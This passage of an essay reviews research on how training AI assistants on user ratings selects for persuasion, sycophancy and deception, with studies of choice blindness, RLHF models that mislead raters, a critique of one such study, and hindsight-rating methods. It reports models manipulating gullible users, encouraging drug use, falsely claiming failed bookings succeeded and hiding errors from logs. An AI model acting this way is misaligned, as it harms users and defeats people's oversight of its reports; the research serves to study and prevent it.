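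Neither experiment shows that steering people badly raises an assistant's rating. The neutral agent had the highest approval in both kinds of scenario, but users rated the agents that steered them badly only slightly lower. An assistant that gains approval by some other means, such as agreeing with the user, could therefore do a fair amount of harm before the harm was visible in its ratings.

### Raters who defend the wrong answer

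Research on *choice blindness* suggests that people often don't hold firmly to their ratings, which would make their judgments easier for an assistant to change. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

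Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on the task that supplies data for RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. On four of the 20, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The workers noticed 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. Wu then showed the participant an answer that described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

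Some of these people probably knew that something was wrong. About 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, many only in a questionnaire at the end, and some wrote justifications that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Paid workers may also prefer not to dispute what a website shows them.

The experiment shows that a preference between two unfamiliar texts is weak enough for the same person to argue for the opposite a few seconds later. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, or even that any are, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, so the original rating was still correct, and real rating platforms do not swap answers. Earlier experiments that Wu cites found that the effect can last. People who had defended the wrong face later preferred it, and people who had defended reversed political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. A user's judgment is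 therefore easy to change for an assistant that keeps talking between its answer and the rating.

Developers also use AI models as judges in place of people. Wu politely told fifteen models that they had picked the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33% of cases. Some models caught the mistake only by checking the reasons they had written. When Wu had them give a verdict without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Disagreement worked far better than misinformation. The typical model gave way in 91% of cases when Wu correctly stated its choice but said that the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. A single sentence can thus be enough to change an AI judge's verdict, although here it came from the person asking for the verdict,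 not from the answer under review.

Wu then tested the effect of bad labels by deliberately swapping some and training reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin by which the smaller of two reward models separated good answers from bad ones. The larger model's margin halved at 33%. The usual accuracy measure barely showed the early damage, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong. Swapping labels on the closest calls did far more harm than swapping them on obvious ones, and a little persuasion is most likely to change a rater's choice when the call is close.

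### The case that people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that all this underrates ordinary people. He argues from evolution that communication can last only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, because listeners who regularly lost out would stop listening. He therefore expects people to have ways of checking what they hear, which he calls *open vigilance* in *Not Born Yesterday*. People weigh how plausible a claim is and how far to trust its source, and they change their minds when they get good reasons. Mercier treats quack medicine and wild rumours as faults in a system that mostly works, not as signs of general gullibility. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, add that people readily update their beliefs about trivial matters but resist changing deeply held ones.

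Evidence from politics supports him. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a campaign must get people's attention before it can persuade them. They compared Claude with a video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, and found the two about equally persuasive. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements did as well as the chatbot or slightly better. After adding the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but they judged the ordinary methods much easier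 to use on a large scale.

Persuasion also fades. In the tuition experiment, Claude's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale within five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

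These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but they apply less to an assistant whose goal is a high rating from its own user. Campaigns spend a lot to reach people, while an assistant spends nothing because the user started the conversation and is waiting for the reply. The small effects of advertising are also a poor guide to the effects of conversation, since field experiments have found that long doorstep conversations with canvassers can durably change political attitudes.

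A change in a user's judgment can fade later without lowering the rating they gave right away. For example, a tenant might be persuaded at three o'clock, press the thumbs-up button, and be furious again by Friday.

Mercier's claim that people are vigilant is harder to answer, and the AI experiments partly support it. The most persuasive systems gave the most reasons, as one would expect if people are open to argument. But a vigilant listener should also discount false reasons, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments apparently could not tell which ones were false. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, the reviewer similarly agrees that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument also applies mainly to beliefs that hurt the believer. A tenant who wrongly accepts the deduction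 loses $1,200, while a novelist who wrongly believes a chapter is brilliant may lose nothing for years.

People may also need some hint of a motive before they become vigilant. Chen and colleagues found that Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI, so being told they were talking to a machine didn't put people on guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning gives some protection. The warning explained that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that someone may have prompted them to persuade, and one version named the side the AI had been told to argue for. A person using an ordinary assistant for help with a lease normally gets no such hint. If training has simply made consoling answers more common, there may not even be a motive to disclose.

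### Opinions, options and lived outcomes

The participants in these experiments judged policies, invented funds, hypothetical quarrels and other people's chatbot answers, usually with little at stake. None were asked to reconsider something that had happened to them, whereas the tenant has lost money and has seen the carpet firsthand.

People should be harder to persuade about something they know first-hand, since no argument will put the $1,200 back in the account. But judging an outcome also takes a standard of comparison, such as what landlords usually deduct or what a court would say, and the assistant can supply one because the tenant came to it without knowing. Many people would also like to feel better about a loss, which helps a consoling assistant. A canvasser talking about rail policy would rarely have that advantage. Researchers could settle some of this by randomly assigning people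 in real deposit disputes to an assistant that consoles them or one that helps with the claim. They would then compare how participants rate the outcome, that day and some months later, with how much money the participants recovered.

Until someone runs it, any ranking of targets by difficulty has to be partly guesswork. From easiest to hardest, a reasonable order is:

1. *Which of two unfamiliar answers is better.* The rater has no stake and no prior view, and Wu's participants argued against their own choices within seconds.
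2. *A choice between new options, such as two funds.* People have preferences about risk but know little about the products. A one-sided conversation flipped far more of them than cards did, though the supplement results show that this varies.
3. *An opinion on a public question.* People arrive with views and some knowledge, and a quarter of an hour moved them about 13 points out of 100.
4. *Whether a past outcome was fair or good enough.* The user knows what happened but may not know what to compare it with. This is the least certain placing, and someone who badly wants reassurance could be much easier to move than this suggests.
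5. *A moral conviction or part of someone's identity.* People have rehearsed their reasons and may have friends who share them. In earlier choice-blindness experiments, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral attitudes, compared with 9% for Wu's chatbot answers.
6. *A plain fact the user can observe.* The program crashes or it runs, and the deposit has arrived or it hasn't. An assistant can still persuade someone that a crash is unimportant, but it has to do so while the error message is on the screen.

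## What training on immediate ratings selects

Researchers instructed most of the models in the persuasion experiments to persuade or to pursue a hidden goal. Training on ratings includes no such instruction, but it can produce the same behaviour by trial and error, because a language model generates its words partly at random and so its answers to the same question vary.

Suppose an assistant answers many tenants' questions about withheld deposits. At first, 5% of its replies console the tenant, one in a thousand contains an unusually good demand letter, and the rest are ordinary. Users press thumbs-up on 60% of the ordinary replies, 80% of the consoling ones and 90% of those with the excellent letter. The developer discards every reply that got no thumbs-up, trains the model to imitate the rest, and repeats. Each kind of reply then grows or shrinks according to its approval rate:

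| Rounds of training | Ordinary | Consoling | Excellent letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50.1% | 46.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 78.7% | 16.6% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

Consolation spreads because it starts out fairly common and users like it. Users like the excellent letter most, so it eventually wins, but it doesn't overtake consolation until round 34. A developer who stops training at round 20 releases an assistant that mostly consoles.

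The example also assumes that every round includes some excellent letters for training to reward. If a round has only 160 conversations, there is an 85% chance that the first round includes none.

### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead the people who check its work when nobody intends it to. Earlier experiments had told models to deceive or had trained them on rewards designed to be exploited.

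The study used two tasks with known answers, so a correct answer can stand in for an improved situation. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a hard problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

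The training rewards imitated human raters. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, the researchers first observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those tests correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

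New raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
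|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters weren't putting in less effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

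After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began an argument defending one answer and ended it defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters struggled to follow the logic and relied on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but was rated lower because it failed the first test the rater tried.

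Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded correctness itself. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model's explanations stayed unconvincing because nothing rewarded them, and many raters marked themselves unsure. These models could therefore improve when the reward measured correctness. The main experiment measured which behaviour emerged more easily from training when the rewards were designed to resemble a hurried rater's judgments. Under the programming reward, a fully correct program scored no higher than a wrong one that passed two easy tests, which made the wrong one a lower-effort substitute in Kleinberg and Raghavan's sense. A developer who compared the two kinds of training by human approval would also have preferred the misleading kind.

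### A problem with the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious flaws in its code. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the stories averaged about 5,000. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified 86 to 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. The original paper doesn't mention either problem.

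The training setup almost guaranteed that persuading users would be easier than giving them correct answers. The model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise one, so trying to be correct barely increased the reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

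They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the story, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the story, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made some difference, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

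The corrected run is at least as informative for this argument as the original. Its reward model was trained on ordinary human preferences and had no access to an answer key, yet training still improved the model's answers once the setup allowed it. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the study with human raters, so the model, which is right 72% of the time, might still be more convincing than before when it is wrong.

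The programming result holds up better. The training code also cut off the descriptions of roughly 30% of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of their critique on LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

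In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original researchers say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document. The second point is somewhat convincing, since few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answer had no access to the story either.

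### Feedback from simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish this feedback from paid annotators' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its answer, but it may have a user's whole conversation history.

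Carroll had already studied this kind of feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. In each round the model held a batch of conversations, a second AI model played the users and scored the replies, and the researchers trained the first model towards the best-scoring conversations and away from the worst. They built four settings:

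| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user is drawn to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| The user is unsure about a risky choice | The user taking the risk, which then turned out well | Leave out the dangers |
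| The user asks a political question | Sharing the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some about risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it was giving harmful advice, which became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the model called it a great idea. In another, it encouraged an organ-transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication.

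These results can't show that misleading users was easier than helping them, because the researchers largely determined how easy each was. In the booking setting the tool always failed, so the model couldn't make a booking and could only report the failure or hide it. In the first setting the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. The experiment does show how quickly training can select a behaviour that is very rare at first, even when earlier safety training discourages it.

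Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible. Each conversation came with a short profile, which described some users as independent and others as gullible or easily influenced. The trained model gave good advice to nearly everyone and harmful advice to the 2%. In one pair of conversations, a man confessed in identical words to shouting at his assistant chef and snapping at his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the profile described him as independent, but when it described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

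The model of effort predicts this result for an assistant that can tell its users apart. A real user's history rarely includes the word "gullible", but in follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the AI model could also use subtler cues, such as small differences in the opening message. With these cues, it sometimes distinguished the groups slightly less well.

Two attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced harmful advice, even when that data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was under control. Even without the safety data, most of the harmful models scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

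The other method used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, although none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but an honest report of a failure still earned bad feedback, so the model learned to discourage people from booking. For example, it told a film fan who was worried about subtitles that reading them through several films can be tiring, and suggested trying a trailer first. Blocking one way of changing the user's judgment had led training to the next easiest one, which was also harder to detect.

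Real people may be harder to mislead than these simulated ones. A language model playing a customer never arrives at a restaurant and finds it has no table, or complains to a friend about last week's advice. Williams and colleagues agree that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general. They argue that it only needs to resemble feedback from a small minority, given how well the model singled out 2% of users. That answers part of the objection, but real users in that minority would still have to reward bad advice as reliably as the simulated ones did.

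They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and call it a conservative estimate because annotators should be harder to exploit than users. Carroll's later work with Chandna and Fluri weakens this evidence, more for the reading task than for the programming task.

### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew, provides some evidence from real users, though not from a controlled experiment. OpenAI thinks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the model's shift towards agreement. It also says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

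OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. Its trial with a small group of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. None of its standard tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

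Just before withdrawing the update, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. It says this quickly reduced much of the harm. Evidently the updated model could still behave less agreeably when instructed to, and training had changed its default behaviour.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems like sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

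### How much raters reward agreement

The effect of training on ratings depends partly on how much more approval an answer gets by agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured this in three public datasets of human preferences. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and assessed whether the claim deserved agreement. In a check, its verdicts matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

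| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This advantage is small, but the tenant example showed that repeated selection can turn a small difference in approval into a large difference in behaviour.

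Much of the advantage of agreeable answers was also legitimate. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points when the user had made a correct factual claim. When the user had taken an indefensible position on a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the answer that agreed less in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They add that a model trained even on a dataset full of correct claims might learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

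The differences between datasets mean that a developer's choice of who rates and what they see can change how hard it is for an assistant to shift a user's judgment relative to improving the user's situation. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who pick the answer they like, much as people press thumbs-up, and they favored agreeing with someone who was in the wrong by the largest margin.

The researchers trained a small model with an AI judge rather than on these datasets. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They then asked Claude to write a grading guide for each value without mentioning agreement. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, they also trained with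 guides that prioritised the opposite of each value.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained on a neutral guide. The gap between the values and their opposites grew steadily, from a third of a percentage point at step 10 to three points at the end. Values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions, so the experiment shows that a well-meant grading guide can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how often it does.

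In a last experiment, the researchers tested 14 existing models, without further training, on invented users' questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the user's own profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed most open to it. Training on users' ratings could therefore build on a difference in treatment that many assistants already show.

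## How later contact with results changes the costs

Almost all the ratings in those experiments came before anyone had seen what the answer led to, but real users live with the results. A tenant who accepts the loss of a deposit on Monday still has $1,200 less when the rent is due on Friday. If a friend in the same building mentions a month later that a two-page letter got their deposit back, the tenant may return to the chat to complain, or press thumbs-down on the next answer.

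Maintaining a false judgment therefore takes continuing effort. To keep the tenant satisfied, the assistant has to explain away the missing money and then the friend's success, and each explanation may fail. A true judgment takes almost no effort to maintain, because a tenant who got the money back can see it in the account. This difference affects training only if some ratings are given after the results arrive.

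The effort needed to maintain a changed judgment also depends on when the user sees the results. A program that crashes does so within minutes, often before the chat has ended, so even an immediate rating partly reflects the crash. A mistake in a tax return may appear two years later, when the user no longer connects it with the conversation. Some results never appear. A tenant who doesn't know that the landlord missed a legal deadline has no reason to revisit the matter. Maintaining a user's belief in bad advice *not* to act takes especially little effort, because the user never sees the alternative. Someone whom an assistant talks out of applying for a job, for example, never learns whether the employer would have said yes.

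### Two ratings

Suppose the developer collects an immediate rating and a *hindsight rating*, which the user gives a month later after seeing at least some of the results. One unit of effort spent improving the user's situation raises both ratings by 2. One unit spent on persuasion during the chat raises the immediate rating by 3, but its effect wears off before the hindsight rating. One unit spent explaining away the results when the user comes back raises the hindsight rating by 3.

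These are the numbers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, with the test and homework marks in place of the two ratings.

To match the effect of one unit of improvement on both ratings, the assistant needs 2/3 of a unit of persuasion in the chat for the immediate rating and another 2/3 later for the hindsight rating. The total, 4/3 units, is more than the improvement takes. Substitutability therefore stays at its maximum of 1, and improvement is the best plan under some weighting of the two ratings, even though persuasion takes fewer units to raise either rating alone.

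The right weights are easy to find when the rates are constant. If the hindsight rating makes up a share *w* of the score and the immediate rating the remaining 1 − *w*, one unit of effort earns:

- 2(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 2 points if it goes to improvement
- 3(1 − *w*) points if it goes to persuasion in the chat
- 3*w* points if it goes to explaining the results away

Improving the user's situation earns the most when *w* is between 1/3 and 2/3. If a developer used only hindsight ratings, the assistant would shift all its effort to explaining away the results, so the developer would do no better than with only immediate ratings.

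This assumes the tenant is as easy to persuade after a month without the money as on the first day. If the missing money makes the tenant harder to persuade, so that a unit of later persuasion adds only 1 point, any *w* above 1/3 works, including hindsight alone.

It also assumes that improvement shows immediately. A well-researched demand letter may look only slightly better than a poor one until the landlord replies. Suppose a unit of improvement adds half a point to the immediate rating and 2 points to the hindsight rating. If a unit of either kind of persuasion still adds 3 points, the assistant can match both gains with 1/6 of a unit of immediate persuasion and 2/3 of a unit of later persuasion. That is only 5/6 of a unit in total, so no weighting of the two ratings elicits improvement. If later persuasion adds only 1 point, a weighting can elicit improvement, provided the hindsight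 rating makes up more than 5/9 of the score. A second rating therefore helps most where the results are hard to dispute.

### Persuasion that lasts

Persuasion can also last until the second rating. If the assistant convinces the tenant that landlords always win these disputes, the tenant may believe it for years and never talk to anyone who knows better. One unit of such persuasion raises both ratings by 3, so 2/3 of a unit raises them as much as a whole unit of improvement. Substitutability falls to 2/3, and no monotone scoring rule elicits improvement, just as with one rating. Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example doesn't include a trick that raises both marks, but their theorem covers that case.

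Most persuasion presumably falls between these extremes. Let *d* be the share of it that lasts until the hindsight rating, so that a unit in the chat adds 3 points to the immediate rating and 3*d* to the hindsight rating. To replace a unit of improvement, the assistant can spend 2/3 of a unit in the chat. The hindsight rating is then 2 − 2*d* points short, which takes a further (2 − 2*d*)/3 units of explaining later. The total is

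2/3 + (2 − 2*d*)/3 = (4 − 2*d*)/3,

which is below 1 whenever *d* is above 1/2. So if more than half of the persuasion lasts, adding a hindsight rating can't make improvement the best plan. If the assistant has no chance to talk to the user again before the hindsight rating, the threshold rises to 2/3.

In the studies of political persuasion, *d* was about 58% after five weeks for college tuition and about 15% after five to ten months for British policy. If judgments of one's own affairs faded at the same speed, five weeks might be too soon for a developer to ask for a second rating. But a tenant's false judgment about a deposit could fade faster than a view about tuition, because the tenant can check it against a bank balance. It could also fade more slowly if the tenant would rather not reopen a painful subject.

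### Many rounds

Users who return week after week give many ratings. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the classroom example to a student who takes a series of tests and wants the highest total mark. Studying for one test also helps on all the later ones, while a copied answer earns marks only once. Studying can therefore earn a higher total even when cheating would earn more on a single test.

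With one rating per round and the usual rates of 3 and 2, a unit of improvement in the first of two rounds earns 2 points now and 2 in the next round. Persuasion that wears off earns only 3. In the second round there is no future left, so persuasion wins by 3 to 2. Harris and colleagues prove a general condition for how many more rounds must follow before an agent will choose the desired action. For one rating and two actions, the number of extra rounds is

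(3 − 2) / (2*p* − 3*q*),

where *p* is the share of improvement that carries over to later rounds and *q* is the share of persuasion that does. This needs 2*p* to be larger than 3*q*. If improvement carries over completely, the result depends on *q* as follows:

| Share of persuasion that carries over | Extra rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 67% or more | no number is enough |

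Harris and colleagues assume for simplicity that only desirable effort accumulates, but they note that their results also hold when undesirable effort does.

Improvement can wear off too. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who moves up or down a series of levels by taking tests, and whose skills decay without practice. Cheating always takes less effort per unit than learning, so someone who thinks only about the next test cheats. But if the tests get harder in small steps, a person who never cheats can do better in the long run than one who never learns. Under other designs, cheating does better, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds in a similar model that how well improvement lasts matters more than how far ahead the person looks.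 When cheating takes extremely little effort, even the best design produces no improvement.

Whether an assistant learns to take later results into account depends on how the developer assigns rewards. If the developer rewards each conversation only by its own rating, the assistant is trained as if every conversation were the last, however often the user returns. For repeated contact to improve its advice, the developer has to link each piece of advice with the ratings the same user gives in later weeks. Those ratings also depend on the assistant's answers to new questions, so the effect of the earlier advice is hard to isolate.

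### A shop assistant rated in hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested hindsight ratings by training chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three options or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see every option's features.

The researchers scored the shopper's situation separately from the shopper's opinion of it, and they call this score *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

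A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper: it talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and judged which of two conversations had gone better. In ordinary RLHF it judged right after deciding, whereas in *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) it first found out whether the purchase had the required feature.

As chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction and true utility moved in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. The same chatbot trained in hindsight ended with a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained in hindsight said that none did. Restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses showed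 the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, half for each kind of chatbot. Participants asked about the feature or the price, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

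| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The misleading chatbot gained only 0.05 of a point in the immediate rating. With about 100 people per group and ratings that typically varied by about a point, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the human study doesn't show that shoppers rewarded the misleading chatbot. But they didn't penalise it until they knew what they had bought. Its rating then fell by more than a point, while the rating of the chatbot trained in hindsight barely changed.

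The simulated shopper seems to have been much easier to please than real people. Its average rating of 0.97 is equivalent to almost 5 out of 5, while people gave an average of 3.74, although the two ratings were for different chatbots. The simulated rater may therefore have created much of the pressure to mislead in this experiment, and training on real shoppers' immediate ratings might have produced less deception.

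The chatbot in the shop could also help only by improving the shopper's choice, because it couldn't find a better television elsewhere or negotiate a lower price. When nothing suitable was on sale, the shopper could do no better than leave without buying. But the chatbot had all the facts in front of it, so a true answer took no more work than a false one. In the deposit case, a true and useful answer takes research, and the user's situation improves only if the landlord then pays. The experiment shows that hindsight can make honesty worthwhile for the chatbot when honesty takes no extra effort, but it doesn't show whether hindsight would also make a week of difficult work worthwhile.

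Training in the shop had some effect on tests outside it. Training on hindsight ratings raised a chatbot's average score for factual accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. On a test of sycophancy, which measured how often answers changed to suit the user's stated preferences, hindsight ratings reduced the rate from 68.5% to 66.7%, and immediate ratings raised it to 70%. The changes in sycophancy are small but in the expected directions.

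### Raters who see only part of what happened

The shoppers learned the one fact that mattered, but most people who rate an assistant's work see less, even afterwards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF produces when the rater sees only part of what happened and guesses the rest. Training then favours whatever looks best given that guess.

They distinguish two ways this goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the assistant looks better than it should because the rater overestimates the outcome by more than they would if the assistant had done the job as well as possible. In *overjustification*, the assistant corrects the rater's unduly low opinion of its work but does the work less well as a result. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both with his childhood chores in a podcast interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*.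 Sweeping dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents would see it was overjustification, since it slowed the cleaning and interrupted their television.

Lang and colleagues' main examples involve an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The numbers below are invented, but the choices come from those examples. Half the assistant's attempts to install a program succeed, and a success is worth 6 points to the user. A failure is worth −2 if the error message is visible, because the user can start fixing the problem, and −5 if the message is suppressed.

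If the log doesn't mention the program, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. A blank log therefore looks like −1, better than the −2 of an honest error message:

| Behaviour | How it looks on average | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, and show any error | 2 | 2 |
| Attempt, and hide any error | 2.5 | 0.5 |
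| Don't attempt | −1 | 0 |

The assistant gets higher ratings for hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. If the user thought that a blank log hid a failure more than 40% of the time, they would rate it lower than an error reported honestly, and hiding errors would no longer raise the assistant's ratings.

More suspicion can also leave the user worse off. Suppose a program that installs silently when all goes well is worth 10 points to the user, and reading a long log that proves it is installed loses them 1 point. A suspicious user who sees no message thinks there is only a 50% chance that the program is installed, so they value silence at 5 points and the long log at 9. Their ratings favour the long log, and they lose a point to overjustification. A trusting user who thinks the chance is 95% values silence at 9.5 points. But the user also sees no message if the assistant does nothing,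 and doing nothing never produces an error message, so the trusting user's ratings favour skipping the installation.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't the best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened.

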